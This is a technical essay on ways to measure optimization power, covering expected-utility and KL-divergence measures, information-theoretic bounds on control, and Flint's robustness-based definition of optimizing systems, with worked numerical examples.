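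They added an informal seventh requirement, that the measure be "interesting and not weird". Their example of weirdness is the sensitivity to an impossible outcome. An interesting measure would lead to insights that are hard to reach by thinking about utility directly.

Constant utility functions, which give every outcome the same value, have to be left out. Their score would have to be zero, because no action changes expected utility. But any other utility function can be scaled down until it is almost constant, and scaling must not change its score, so continuity would force every score to be zero.

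### Expected utility again

With that exception, a measure meets all six requirements exactly when it has the form

Op(P₀, P, u) = a × (E_P(u) − E_P₀(u))

where a is positive and may depend on the default and the utility function, but not on the action. It must vary continuously, and doubling the utilities must halve it. In other words, Op is the expected value of a rescaled version of u, with the zero point chosen so that the default scores zero.

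By convex-linearity, each outcome x has its own score f(x). Let A be the best outcome and C the worst. Any other outcome B has the same utility as some gamble that gives A with probability t and C otherwise. B and the gamble must have the same score. If the gamble scored less, we could raise t slightly so that the gamble had a higher utility than B but still a lower score, which would violate strict monotonicity. The same argument, lowering t instead, shows that the gamble can't score more. So f(B) is a fraction t of the way from f(C) to f(A), just as u(B) is a fraction t of the way from u(C) to u(A). f is therefore u with a different scale and zero point. The fourth requirement sets the zero point, and the two invariance requirements make f the same for every version of u. Conversely, a short check confirms that every formula of this form meets the requirements.

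MacDermott and Oldenziel had hoped for a measure that relates to utility as information relates to probability. The measure they found is more like odds, which restate a probability in another form. They call the result "moderately strong evidence" that no measure can meet the six requirements and also be interesting.

It isn't a strict impossibility, because "interesting" has no formal definition and *a* could depend on the default and the utilities in some subtle way. But whatever *a* is, an action that gains twice as much expected utility as another scores twice as much, so *a* can matter only when we compare different problems. For example, we could divide the gain by the standard deviation of utility under the default. A score of 2 would then mean two standard deviations better than the default average, and outcomes that never happen would have no effect. However, this score is undefined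 when the default is certain, and it isn't in bits.

### Garrabrant's smallest disturbance

To get something new, one of the requirements has to go. Scott Garrabrant, another AI safety researcher, suggested a measure that gives up convex-linearity. It starts from a measure of how much an action disturbs the world, regardless of any goal, for which *Optimisation Measures* uses the KL divergence from the default. The action's score is the smallest disturbance that would have done at least as well:

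Op(P₀, P, u) = the minimum of D(P₀‖P') over all P' with E_P'(u) ≥ E_P(u)

An action that turns the world upside down for a small gain earns only the few bits that the gain required.

If there are only two outcomes, success and failure, doing at least as well means succeeding at least as often. Let d be the default chance of success and s the chance under the action. When s is at least d, the score is

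d log₂(d/s) + (1 − d) log₂((1 − d)/(1 − s))

The scores don't depend on the utilities, which is correct because two outcomes give no ratios of utility differences. If success and failure are equally likely by default, the scores are as follows.

| Chance of success | Garrabrant's measure (bits) | Average ranking bits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.5 |
| 75% | 0.21 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 0.74 | 0.9 |
| 99% | 2.33 | 0.99 |
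| 100% | infinite | 1 |

If a fair coin decides between doing nothing, which scores 0 bits, and the action that succeeds 90% of the time, which scores 0.74 bits, the chance of success is 70%. That scores 0.13 bits, less than the average of the two scores, 0.37. So we can't say how many bits a single success was worth. MacDermott and Oldenziel compare this to having entropy without information.

The infinite score in the last row is awkward because every controller that always succeeds gets it, however easy the task, unless success was already certain by default. A result from statistics helps explain it. *KL-UCB-switch* (Garivier, Hadiji and colleagues, 2018) studies a gambler who chooses repeatedly among slot machines with unknown payouts. There, nearly the same formula measures how easy it is to tell that one machine is worse than the best. Under any reasonable strategy, the number of times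 the gambler plays the worse machine grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the total number of plays, divided by this measure. If the worse machine pays out half the time and the best one 75% of the time, the gambler must play the worse one about 4.8 more times whenever the total doubles. If the best pays out 90% of the time, the figure is 1.4. If the best always pays out, the measure is infinite, because a single failure is enough to show that a machine doesn't always pay.

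Garrabrant's number therefore measures how quickly someone watching the default would notice that it falls short of what the action achieves. This meaning is clear, but it isn't obviously the one we want from a measure of optimization power.

Reversing the KL divergence to D(P'‖P₀) removes the infinity. From the same 50/50 default, a 90% chance of success scores 0.53 bits and certain success scores 1 bit, the same as its ranking bits. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) arrives at a very similar measure by another route. It measures how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it pursues a given utility function, with some randomness, than by assuming it acts at random. In the paper's example, a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time scores 0.28 bits, and a mouse that always gets the cheese scores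 1 bit. For a single decision, the score equals the smallest reversed divergence from random behaviour among all behaviours with the same expected utility.

Doubling the utilities does not change the mouse's score, because the best-fitting degree of randomness adjusts to compensate. However, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit. MacDermott and colleagues note that such behaviour could be given a negative score, but they leave the measure unsigned for simplicity.

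### Three outcomes, three measures

With three outcomes, the spacing of the utilities starts to matter. *Optimisation Measures* uses the utilities 0, 3 and 4, with equal default probabilities, to show that ranking bits violate strict monotonicity. The table adds two rows to the post's two actions and divides the gain in expected utility by 4, the difference between the best and worst utilities.

| Action | Expected utility | Rescaled gain | Average ranking bits | Garrabrant's measure (bits) |
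|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2.33 | 0 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Always the middle outcome | 3 | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| Worst or best, 50/50 | 2 | −0.08 | 0.79 | −0.02 |
| Always the best outcome | 4 | 0.42 | 1.58 | infinite |

Ranking bits reverse the correct order of the first three rows. They score the gamble between worst and best highest, then doing nothing, then the middle outcome. This happens because averaging ranking bits amounts to using 0, 0.58 and 1.58 as utilities, which puts the middle outcome 37% of the way from worst to best instead of 75%.

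Doing nothing scores 0.72 bits, so ranking bits also fail the requirement that the score be zero when expected utility is unchanged. They fail continuity too. As the middle outcome's utility rises from 3 towards 4, the best outcome's score stays at 1.58 bits, then drops to 0.58 when the two tie. Ranking bits do satisfy the two invariance requirements and convex-linearity.

Garrabrant's measure orders all four rows correctly. The smallest change that gives an expected utility of 3 is to move the probabilities of the worst, middle and best outcomes from a third each to 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, which is a change of 0.14 bits. An action that always produces the middle outcome changes the default probabilities far more, but the measure doesn't count the excess.

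The negative score in the table comes from MacDermott and Oldenziel's extension of Garrabrant's idea, which originally gave zero to any action that lowers expected utility. The extension subtracts the smallest disturbance that would lead from the action's results back to something as good as the default. The combined measure is not strictly monotonic for losses, although they state that it is. An action that gives the worst outcome 33% of the time and the middle one otherwise has an expected utility of 2.01, compared with 2 for the gamble, yet it scores lower, at −0.044 bits compared with −0.020. A footnote in the post suggests an alternative for deliberate harm, the smallest disturbance needed to do even worse. If "worse" means at least as badly as the action did, this version depends on the action only through its expected utility, so it avoids the monotonicity problem.

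### Orderings and gambles

A commenter on *Optimisation Measures* questioned strict monotonicity with the example of someone who wants to maximize income and could either take a menial job or rob a person at gunpoint and get away with it. Under strict monotonicity, the job scores higher if it pays more, even though the robbery may well be harder to pull off. The reply was that we may want to credit only useful optimization. In response to a different comment, one of the post's authors conceded that strict monotonicity and the zero requirement could probably be dropped, given a good argument about what the measure is for, but thought that invariance has to be kept.

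Altair raises a deeper objection in *draft introduction to optimization* (2023). He says that optimization happens when a system's state moves up an ordering, which is "emphatically not a utility function" and needn't be anybody's preference. When space probes land on a planet and roll to the bottoms of its craters, the ordering is "lower is better". Altair measures the movement by the difference in ranking bits between two states. Going from fifth best to second best of eight equally likely states counts as 1.32 bits, and staying in the same state counts as zero.

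On this view, only agents need utilities, because agents choose between gambles. In the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Altair imagines five states, ranked from A at the bottom to E at the top. One action leads to B with a 30% chance and otherwise to D. Another leads to A with a 40% chance and otherwise to E. The ranking alone doesn't determine which action is better. If the utilities are equally spaced, both actions have the same expected utility, so making E slightly better or worse would change which one to choose. Altair argues that natural selection and gradient descent, the step-by-step method used to train neural networks, never face such a choice because they just move up or down.

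*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) replies that anyone who wants to compare optimizers does face it. Most real environments involve chance, so each system will usually produce a distribution of outcomes, and an ordering of states doesn't determine which distribution is higher. The same difficulty arises when comparing outcomes over time, because an ordering gives no way to average a good moment with a bad one. Altair's bits can be averaged, but then the best optimizer is the one with the highest expected value on a particular numerical scale, so the comparison no longer depends on the ordering alone.

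This reply seems right about measurement. As the table shows, averaged ranking bits are utilities whose spacing comes from the default rather than from anyone's preferences. The reply doesn't affect Altair's definition where a system follows a single path with no chance involved, which is the setting he says he works in. Dovetail's *Optimization*, an undated wiki page, measures any optimizing system by how far up an ordering it goes, and adds expected utility as a further measure for systems in which some part is the optimizer.

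MacDermott and Oldenziel raise the possibility that utility is already the right measure of optimization, even though probability had to be transformed before it could measure information. They also wonder whether the analogy with Shannon puts form before substance, and whether it would be better to start from a clear practical use. For choosing among actions with one fixed goal, their theorem supports using utility directly, since expected utility already ranks the actions and gives the relative sizes of the gains. But we can't use it to compare how strongly a thermostat and a chess program optimize, because their utilities have no common unit.

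## Information bounds for a stated goal

Utilities have no common unit, so one could instead compare a thermostat with a chess program by how many bits of information each needs to reach its goal.

Replacing entropy with expected utility in the Touchette–Lloyd bound gives a true but useless result. A controller's expected gain is an average over state-action pairs, so it can't exceed the gain from the best pair. A blind controller that starts in that state and always takes that action gains exactly this much. Since the blind maximum ranges over all starting distributions, it is already at least as large as any sighted controller's gain, and the information term is unnecessary. For the password lock, the bound would only mean that no controller does better than a blind one that happens to enter the correct password.

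The original proof carries over to the KL divergence from a fixed distribution. A controller can increase that divergence by at most the corresponding blind maximum plus I(X;C). Entropy reduction is the special case in which the fixed distribution is uniform. But this bound limits how far a controller can move a system away from the fixed distribution, not how close it can bring the system to a goal.

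### Approaching a goal distribution

A theorem from 2026 deals with this by keeping the actual starting distribution. The goal is a distribution G over final states, which may differ from one starting state to another. If P(x'|x) is the distribution of final states that a controller produces from x, its loss is

L = Σ p(x) D(G‖P(·|x))

When the goal is certain success, the divergence for each starting state is log₂(1/s), where s is the chance of success from that state. A controller that always succeeds has zero loss.

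The theorem compares a controller with its shuffled version, which takes each action equally often but independently of the state:

L(shuffled) − L(controller) ≤ I(X;C) + K√L(controller)

K depends only on the starting distribution. For N equally likely states, K = 1.25 + 0.59 log₂ N is large enough for the inequality to hold. The best blind controller's loss is at most the shuffled controller's loss, so the inequality still holds when the best blind loss replaces the shuffled loss.

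The proof fixes a starting state, from which the controller produces outcome distribution P and its shuffled version produces Q. The two controllers' losses differ by the average of log₂(P/Q) under the goal distribution G. If the controller meets its goal exactly, G equals P and this average is D(P‖Q). By the data-processing inequality, D(P‖Q) is at most the divergence between the two controllers' action probabilities in that state. Averaged over the states, that divergence is I(X;C).

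If the controller comes close to its goal but doesn't fully reach it, the average under G differs from the average under P. But the shuffled controller's probability of taking any action is at least p(x) times the original controller's probability of taking it in state x, so P/Q is at most 1/p(x). This bound and a similar estimate for outcomes where Q is larger than P keep the difference between the averages below a multiple of √L.

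Suppose it rains on half the days. A person can go out with an umbrella, go out without one or stay at home, and the goal is to be outside with an umbrella if and only if it is raining. The best blind policy is to toss a coin to decide whether to take the umbrella, which has a loss of 1 bit. A person who gets it right 99% of the time in either weather has a loss of 0.01 bits, and the correction K√L is 0.22 bits. This person must therefore have used at least 0.76 bits of information about the weather. If all the mistakes are about whether to take the umbrella, the person actually used 0.92 bits.

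The Touchette–Lloyd bound is uninformative here. Let X be the weather and let X' record only whether the person is outside and properly equipped. Staying at home makes X' certain, so a blind controller can remove the whole bit of entropy. The excess reduction is therefore zero for someone who always succeeds and −0.08 bits for someone who succeeds 99% of the time.

The correction term can't be dropped, because in this example the loss falls by 0.99 bits while the person uses only 0.92. But the term also weakens the bound. At 90% success, the theorem guarantees only 0.13 bits, although the task requires at least 0.53, and below about 88% it guarantees nothing. The earlier bound on the probability of success gives the exact minimum in this example, so it is better for a single target that the controller sometimes misses. The new theorem is better when the controller succeeds every time but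 different states need different actions.

### Six faults and five repairs

A service can fail in six ways, and an engineer can attempt one of five repairs, R1 to R5. (The probabilities here are chosen to make the arithmetic easy.)

| Fault | Probability | Repairs that work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | R1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | R1, R2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | R2, R3 |
| 4 | 1/8 | R3, R4 |
| 5 | 1/8 | R4, R5 |
| 6 | 1/8 | R5 |

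The engineer restores the service every time, so the engineer's loss is zero and the correction in the theorem is also zero. The theorem then implies that the engineer must have at least as many bits of information about the fault as the loss of the best blind controller.

A simple iteration finds that loss. Let r(c) be the probability that a blind controller takes action c, and start with all actions equally likely. Then repeatedly replace r(c) with

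r(c) × Σ p(x) G(x') p(x'|x,c) / P(x'|x)

where the sum runs over starting and final states and P comes from the current r. In the example, this means taking the faults that a repair fixes, dividing each fault's probability by the current chance of fixing it, and adding up the results. R1 fixes fault 1, which has a 20% chance of repair at first, and fault 2, which has a 40% chance. Its multiplier is 0.25/0.2 + 0.25/0.4 = 1.875, so its probability rises from 20% to 37.5%. Astronomers sharpen blurred images with the same kind of update, known as the Richardson–Lucy algorithm.

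The loss starts at 1.70 bits and falls to 1.53 after one round and 1.52 after two. Its minimum is 1.5 bits, reached by using R1 half the time and R3 and R5 a quarter of the time each. After n rounds the loss is within log₂(number of actions)/n bits of the minimum, so after 100 rounds the error is below 0.024 bits. The method requires only that, from every possible start, some action gives each desired outcome a positive probability.

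The blind maximum is harder to find because it requires a separate search over all starting distributions for each action. With a million states and five actions, that means five searches over distributions on a million states, instead of one search over five probabilities. It also requires knowing what the actions would do in states that never occur.

The Touchette–Lloyd bound also gives a weaker result in this example. The fault has 2.5 bits of entropy, and the engineer removes all of it from the record of whether the service is running. But if R1 is used when the fault is one of four equally likely faults it can't fix, the service is certain to stay down, which counts as two bits of entropy reduction. The bound therefore guarantees only half a bit of information. The bound on success probability, with the best blind controller as its baseline, guarantees one bit, because always using R1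 works half the time.

The figure of 1.5 bits is the best possible, because an engineer who uses R1 for faults 1 and 2, R3 for 3 and 4, and R5 for 5 and 6 always succeeds with exactly 1.5 bits. In general, if each action either certainly works or certainly fails in each state, the best blind loss equals the least information a controller needs to always succeed.

Another engineer might use R1 for fault 1, R2 for fault 2, R3 for fault 3, R4 for faults 4 and 5, and R5 for fault 6. This also works every time but uses 2.25 bits. Someone who sees only that the service comes back can infer that either engineer used at least 1.5 bits. If they also know how often the second engineer uses each repair, they can use the shuffled baseline to infer at least 1.66 bits for that engineer.

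The baseline can also be a controller that sees part of the state. The theorem then limits the information used beyond that part. If a warning light shows whether the fault is one of the first two, the best controller that sees only the light has a loss of half a bit. The light supplies one bit, which together with the half-bit loss adds up to the original 1.5 bits.

However, a lower loss doesn't always mean a higher success rate. An engineer who always uses R1 repairs half of all failures but has an infinite loss, because this policy never fixes faults 3 to 6. Picking repairs at random has a loss of 1.70 bits but succeeds 32.5% of the time, and the blind controller with the lowest loss succeeds only 37.5% of the time. A company that just wants as many repairs as possible should therefore prefer R1.

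### Goals that call for variety

Because the goal is a distribution, the theorem also covers the cases where low entropy was the wrong aim. For the courier with 1,024 possible addresses, the goal is to have the parcel at the right one. The best blind courier picks an address at random and has a loss of ten bits, so a courier who always delivers correctly needs ten bits of information. In matching pennies, the goal is a fair coin whatever the starting state, which a blind player can produce without any information.

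Poker lies between these cases. Good players often vary their actions even with the same hand. Suppose the best play is to raise 75% of the time with a strong hand and 25% of the time with a weak one, and otherwise fold. If both hands are equally likely, the player's action has one bit of entropy, the maximum for two actions. A player who ignores the hand does best by raising half the time, with a loss of 0.19 bits. Playing perfectly therefore requires at least 0.19 bits of information about the hand, and the best play uses exactly that much.

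### The least information for a given success rate

A controller often does not need to succeed perfectly. Shannon's rate–distortion theory gives the minimum number of bits needed to describe something within a given average error. Applied to decisions, the same mathematics gives the minimum I(X;C) a controller needs to reach a given expected performance.

Suppose a key is equally likely to be in any of eight drawers, and the controller may open only one. Finding it with probability s requires at least

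3 − h(s) − (1 − s) log₂ 7 bits

where h(s) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability s.

| Chance of finding the key | Least information (bits) |
|---|---|
| 12.5% | 0 |
| 25% | 0.08 |
| 50% | 0.60 |
| 75% | 1.49 |
| 90% | 2.25 |
| 99% | 2.89 |
| 100% | 3 |

The last percentage points cost the most. Going from 50% to 51% takes 0.03 bits, and going from 99% to 100% takes 0.11.

A controller reaches this minimum if its sensor indicates the right drawer with probability s and is otherwise equally likely to indicate any of the others. Most sensors don't work this way. If the controller reads two of the three binary digits in the drawer's number and guesses the third, it uses two bits to succeed half the time, more than three times the minimum.

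For the repair service, the curve runs from 50% success with no information to 100% with 1.5 bits. The best blind loss is therefore the zero-information end of the older curve, and the 2026 theorem gives a way to calculate it.

With utilities instead of success and failure, the controller that uses the least information for its expected utility takes action c in state x with a probability proportional to

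r(c) × 2^(u(x,c)/α)

Here r(c) is how often it takes that action overall, and α is the utility one more bit must add to be worth using. This is closely related to the general form of Ortega and Braun's theory, in which an agent weighs expected utility against a penalty for departing from a reference behaviour. If the reference is the agent's own average behaviour and KL divergence measures the departure, the average departure is I(X;C).

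The factor r(c) means that a controller with little information is biased towards its usual actions. *Use-dependent Biases as Optimal Action under Information Bottleneck* (2024) applies this framework to movement control. Following Tishby and Polani (2010), it treats the limits of the sensorimotor system as a cap on the mutual information between sensory states and actions.

### Holding a noisy system near its target

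Leighton and colleagues use their bound for steady control to derive curves of the best possible performance at each information rate. Among the steady-state distributions that achieve a given performance, they look for the one whose entropy would rise most slowly if the control stopped. Without passive jumps, this is mathematically the same as finding the lowest-energy state of a quantum system, so existing solutions from physics apply.

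For a bit that flips by itself at rate γ, keeping it at 0 for a fraction ρ of the time requires at least

(2ρ − 1) γ log₂(ρ/(1 − ρ)) bits per second

If γ is one flip per second, the minimum rate is 2.5 bits per second to meet the goal 90% of the time, 6.5 for 99% and 9.9 for 99.9%. Perfect performance would require an infinite rate, unlike in the search for the key.

Noise also makes tighter control require extra information continually, whereas in the noise-free logistic map it took extra information only once. Leighton and colleagues consider a particle that a spring-like force pulls towards a point while random knocks spread it out. Without control, its position has a variance of 1 in their units. Because the knocks never stop, holding the variance at a smaller value s requires at least 1.44 × (1/s − 1) bits per unit of time, which is 1.4 bits for half the natural variance and 13 bits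 for a tenth of it.

Making the variance larger takes no information at all, since the controller can just shake the particle at random.

The older data-rate rule, which adds up the growth rates of small errors, leaves out the information needed to counter noise. In one of the paper's examples, a particle moves in a landscape shaped like a sombrero, with a peak in the middle and a circular valley around it. The rule gives a minimum of 2.9 bits per unit of time for holding the particle on the peak, where errors grow, but no positive minimum for holding it at a point in the valley, where they don't. Noise still pushes the particle away from that point, and the new bound shows that keeping it close also takes information.

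Bacteria that swim towards food face a similar problem. In the model that Leighton and colleagues use, a cell swims at constant speed in two dimensions while random turning scrambles its direction. Its performance is the fraction of its speed that carries it up the concentration gradient. At low information rates, the best possible fraction grows with the square root of the information rate, so doubling the fraction requires four times the rate.

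Mattingly and colleagues estimated in 2021 that bacteria navigating in this way obtain information on the order of 0.01 bits per second. If random turning has a diffusion coefficient of 0.1 per second, this rate would let an ideal controller climb at about 19% of its swimming speed.

Real cells have fewer options than the ideal controller, which steers smoothly using its exact heading. *E. coli* swims straight for a while and then tumbles into a random new direction, which in the model does much worse than the ideal at the same information rate. *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* and *Vibrio cholerae* reverse direction. Leighton and colleagues prove that, when information is scarce, a reversing strategy can reach the theoretical limit even if the cell senses only how directly it is heading up the gradient. The cell needs no memory and only has to reverse more often when it is heading the wrong way.

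They consider it plausible that these microbes evolved to use the best strategy available to them. The evidence is indirect because it rests on a simplified model and an order-of-magnitude estimate. In addition, *E. coli* has the same problem but uses the worse strategy.

### Goals with equal prices

All of these results give the least information, in bits, that a controller needs to achieve a goal. Someone has to supply the goal first, and goals of very different value can require the same amount. In the model of bacterial navigation, swimming up a gradient takes the same information whether the substance is a nutrient or a poison. Keeping a noisy bit at 1 for 90% of the time takes as much information as keeping it at 0 for 90% of the time, even if one setting turns on a hospital's power and the other turns it off.

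Changing the goal can also turn complete failure into complete success. Someone who takes an umbrella only on dry days has an infinite loss if the goal is to be properly equipped. The loss is zero if the goal is to be badly equipped, and the theorem then implies one bit of information about the weather.

The information needed to reach a goal also depends on which actions are available. If the engineer gets a sixth repair that fixes every fault, restoring the service no longer requires any information about the fault, though the restored service is worth just as much to the company. By contrast, finding one particular grain among a million takes about 20 bits, even if nobody has any use for it.

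The same thing happens when we count information about the dynamics instead of the state. Suppose an environment has 10 states and 4 actions, and we know nothing about what the actions do, so we treat all transition probabilities as equally likely. The reward depends only on the state, and we learn which action in each state maximizes the total reward, with later rewards counting for less. Relabelling the actions in a state turns any environment into another that is equally likely but has a different best policy. Each of the 4¹⁰ policies is therefore best in an equal share of environments, so learning which one is best gives us log₂ 4¹⁰ = 20 bits about the dynamics.

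This number is the same for every reward that isn't constant across the states. A policy that visits a particular state as often as possible and one that avoids it as much as possible both carry 20 bits.

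## Definitions based on robustness to disturbance

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint looks for the goal in what the system does, whereas rankings, utilities and goal distributions all come from outside the system. He defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move to a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set of starting states, called the basin of attraction. It also keeps moving towards the same target set if something disturbs it on the way.

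The system includes everything involved. Flint imagines a sealed chamber containing builders, food, materials and the plans for a house. If someone takes down a few walls at night, the builders replace them the next day, and the house still ends up matching the plans. If someone scrambles the atoms in the chamber, no house gets built, because the system has left its basin of attraction.

### The square root of two and a ball in a valley

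One of Flint's examples is a short program that finds √2. It starts with a guess, x = 1, and repeatedly takes a small step down the slope of (x² − 2)², which is lowest where x² is 2. If someone uses a debugger to overwrite the guess while the program runs, the next step starts from the new value, and the program still ends at √2. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such a change.

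The basin is much smaller than the set of all numbers the computer can store, which is what Flint takes it to be. With the step size in his code, a guess of −1 leads to −√2, and a guess larger than about 22.4 makes the following guesses grow until the program crashes. How robust the program is therefore depends on the disturbances we expect. If the debugger writes a random number between 0 and 10, the program practically always recovers. If the number is between −10 and 10, it recovers half the time, and if it is between −100 and 100, only 11% of the time. Researchers who study dynamical systems call the probability of returning after a random disturbance *basin stability*.

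Flint describes optimizing systems along three dimensions:

- **Robustness** is how many kinds of disturbance the system can absorb, and how large they can be.
- **Duality** is how clearly we can divide the system into a part that optimizes and a part that it acts on.
- **Retargetability** is whether a microscopic change can give the system a different target set while leaving it an optimizing system.

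A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom even if someone moves it or changes its speed, but not if someone turns it into a cube. No separate part does the optimizing, and no microscopic change would send the ball somewhere else. If the valley also contains a robot programmed to get the ball to the bottom, the robot can lift the ball over a barrier that someone builds across the slope. In this system, the robot is clearly the part that optimizes, and changing one sign in its code could make it carry the ball to the highest point instead.

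A system can rank high on one of these dimensions and low on another. A tree is very robust because it can regrow from its stump, but Flint argues that no part of it is the optimizer. Retargeting it, for example to grow leaves of a different shape, would require changing the DNA in all its cells at once.

The robot makes the system more robust in some ways, but Flint points out that it also adds weaknesses. Flipping a single bit in its memory might disable it, while few microscopic changes would stop a ball from rolling. Ranking the two valleys therefore requires deciding how much barriers matter compared with flipped bits.

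### Two controllers with the same entropy reduction

Flint's definition has a simple connection to entropy. As with any target set, a system that always ends in one of T target states must remove at least H(X) − log₂ T bits. If it is equally likely to start in any of the B states in its basin, H(X) is log₂ B, so

H(X) − H(X') ≥ log₂(B/T)

Touchette and Lloyd had already described control similarly, as confining a system to the smallest possible set of states from a wide range of starting conditions. In the example of the ball in the valley, entropy falls by the same amount with or without the robot. The robot makes a difference only when something gets in the ball's way.

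To isolate this difference, suppose a cart is equally likely to start at any of 16 positions on a circular track. Each second for 30 seconds, a controller can move the cart back one place or leave it where it is. The target is position 0. One controller reads the position once, at the start, then makes the number of moves needed to reach 0. Another reads the position every second and moves the cart back whenever it isn't at 0.

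If nothing disturbs the cart, the two controllers make the same moves. Both remove four bits of entropy and use four bits of information. The blind maximum is zero because the moves only rotate the positions, so the excess reduction is also four bits for both. If the default is uniform, both controllers also have four ranking bits.

Suppose someone pushes the cart three places forward after 15 seconds. The replaying controller has already made all its moves, so the cart stays at position 3, while the correcting controller brings it back to 0. Entropy reduction doesn't detect even this failure, because a cart that always ends at 3 is as predictable as one that always ends at 0.

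One reviewer of Flint's essay argued that the phrase "despite perturbations" is redundant, because a system will still reach the target set as long as a disturbance leaves it inside its basin. This is correct if the state includes everything that affects what happens next. For the replaying controller, that includes the number of moves it still has to make. With 16 positions and 16 possible numbers of moves, there are 256 states, and the cart ends at 0 only from the 16 in which its position equals the number of moves left. These 16 states are the basin, and the push takes the system out of it. If the correcting controller has the same memory but doesn't use it, all 256 states lead to position 0.

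The two controllers therefore have different basins but the same ratio B/T, which is 16. The replaying controller has 16 states in its basin and one target state, with the cart at 0 and no moves left. The correcting controller has 256 states in its basin and 16 target states, because its unused memory can contain anything. To see the difference in robustness, we have to compare each basin with all the states that a disturbance might produce. The replaying controller's basin covers a sixteenth of these states, while the correcting controller's covers all of them.

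### Counting the disturbance as part of the state

An information measure can capture the difference if we treat the disturbance as random. Touchette and Lloyd represent noise by a random variable Z, which determines the final state together with the initial state and the action. They prove that control is perfect only if the final state is independent of Z, given the initial state and the action. They also prove that, with the best choice of actions, the remaining uncertainty about the final state is at most the entropy of Z. If the push is equally likely to be any distance from 0 to 15 places, Z has four bits of entropy. A controller that fixes its moves before the push leaves four bits of uncertainty about the final position, which is the worst case their theorem allows.

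However, adding the noise to the dynamics isn't enough without also changing X. Suppose a third controller does nothing for 15 seconds, then reads the position after the push and moves the cart to 0. Its moves depend on the starting position plus the push. Since the push is completely random, this sum is independent of the starting position, so I(X;C) is zero. The blind maximum is also zero, but the controller removes four bits of entropy, which seems to violate the Touchette–Lloyd bound.

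The bound assumes that a controller observes only X, but this controller also observes the effect of the push. If X includes both the starting position and the push, its entropy is eight bits and the bound holds again. In the table, X' is the cart's final position.

| Controller | Entropy removed (bits) | Excess reduction (bits) | Information used (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replays its moves | 4 | 0 | 4 |
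| Corrects throughout | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Waits, then corrects | 8 | 4 | 4 |

The blind maximum is now four bits, because X consists of two numbers and X' of only one. The replaying controller gets no credit, since a blind controller would leave the final position equally uncertain. The repair therefore works in this example, but it requires specifying how likely the disturbances are. If a random push occurs in only one run in ten, the replaying controller leaves 0.8 bits of uncertainty about the final position, and if it occurs in one run in a thousand, 0.014 bits. The correcting controller leaves none in either case. For the same two controllers, the gap can thus range from four bits to almost nothing, depending on how likely a push is.

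The kind and timing of the disturbance matter too. Both controllers fail if someone cuts the power, and a push in the last second leaves the correcting controller no time to respond. Flint suggests adding a time limit to the definition because any closed system eventually runs out of power and decays.

*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (2021) defines robustness using a set of possible surroundings instead of probabilities. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that live or die according to fixed rules. A pattern of cells is robust for a property within a set of surroundings if it leads to that property in all of them. For example, a pattern called an eater destroys gliders, which are small patterns that travel across the grid, and ends up alone on the board. Disturbances are part of the surroundings from the start, so a pattern can be disturbed after 100 steps by initially placing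 a glider where it will hit the pattern at that step.

This definition makes the two carts easy to compare, since only the correcting controller succeeds for every possible push. But someone still has to choose the set of surroundings, and a single failure disqualifies a system, so one that fails in a billionth of the surroundings is treated the same as one that fails in all of them.

The essay also suggests that robustness may conflict with retargetability. A computer built inside the Game of Life can pursue a different target if its input changes, so it isn't robust to surroundings that change its input.

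### Lids, satellites and high entropy

Filan's bottle lid keeps water in a bottle, but Flint doesn't count the bottle, lid and water as an optimizing system. He takes both the basin and the target set to be all arrangements in which the water is inside the bottle, so B/T is 1 and its logarithm is zero. The lid also doesn't bring back a water molecule that someone puts outside the bottle.

The second reason is stronger, because the first depends on where we draw the basin's boundary. We could include arrangements with water outside the bottle in the basin, which would make the target set smaller than the basin. A bottle with an ordinary lid would still not qualify, because the water outside doesn't tend to return. But a lid that let molecules in but not out would eventually collect all the water vapour in a sealed room, and Flint's definition would count that system as an optimizing system.

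A commenter on Filan's post imagined a superintelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms, dedicated to staying on its bottle. Left undisturbed on a shelf, it does the same as an ordinary cap, but it would stay on in far more circumstances, including when people try to remove it. Like the two carts, the two caps can have identical entropy figures until something disturbs them.

Flint says a satellite fails his test because a change in its velocity puts it into a new orbit, and it has no tendency to return to the old one. But elsewhere in the essay, he gives a satellite in orbit as an example of a system that settles into a loop of target states. The first description is right for an ideal orbit. In a low orbit, thin air slows a real satellite until it falls, so it behaves like the ball in the valley if the target set is "wreckage on the ground". A satellite with thrusters that correct its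 course is an optimizing system with its original orbit as the target.

Flint also rules out a billiard table, because moving one ball changes where the balls come to rest. But if the target set contains every arrangement in which all the balls are still, the table reaches it from any start, however the balls are pushed on the way. So the system's behaviour doesn't fully determine the goal, and someone still has to choose which target set to test.

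High entropy is a harder case, because closed systems do tend towards it despite disturbances. Flint answers that nearly all possible states of the universe are already close to maximum entropy, so the target set is almost as large as the basin. At most, the universe is an extremely weak optimizing system. For example, if someone keeps shaking a tray of 100 coins, it will nearly always show between 35 and 65 heads, even if all the coins started heads up. But 99.8% of all arrangements are in that range, so log₂(B/T) is only 0.003 bits.

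The same answer applies to death, since the atoms of an organism can form far more dead arrangements than living ones. It doesn't apply when death is a single state, such as the empty board in the Game of Life. Isolated live cells die in one step there, so many different boards quickly become empty. *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* describes initially counting the empty board as an optimizing system, then rejecting that view because any finite pattern is equally robust to stray cells that die out, so every finite pattern would qualify.

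### Differences from Yudkowsky's measure

Flint says his definition differs from Yudkowsky's in two ways. He considers whole systems and doesn't assume that they contain a separate optimizer. He also judges whether something is optimization by whether the system would still reach its target after a disturbance, while Yudkowsky judges it by how improbable the outcome is.

The replaying controller and the ball show that a system can pass either test without passing the other. The controller achieves a one-in-sixteen outcome but fails if it is disturbed by a push. The ball still reaches the bottom after a push, but this counts for no ranking bits against a default that includes gravity, because the ball would roll there anyway.

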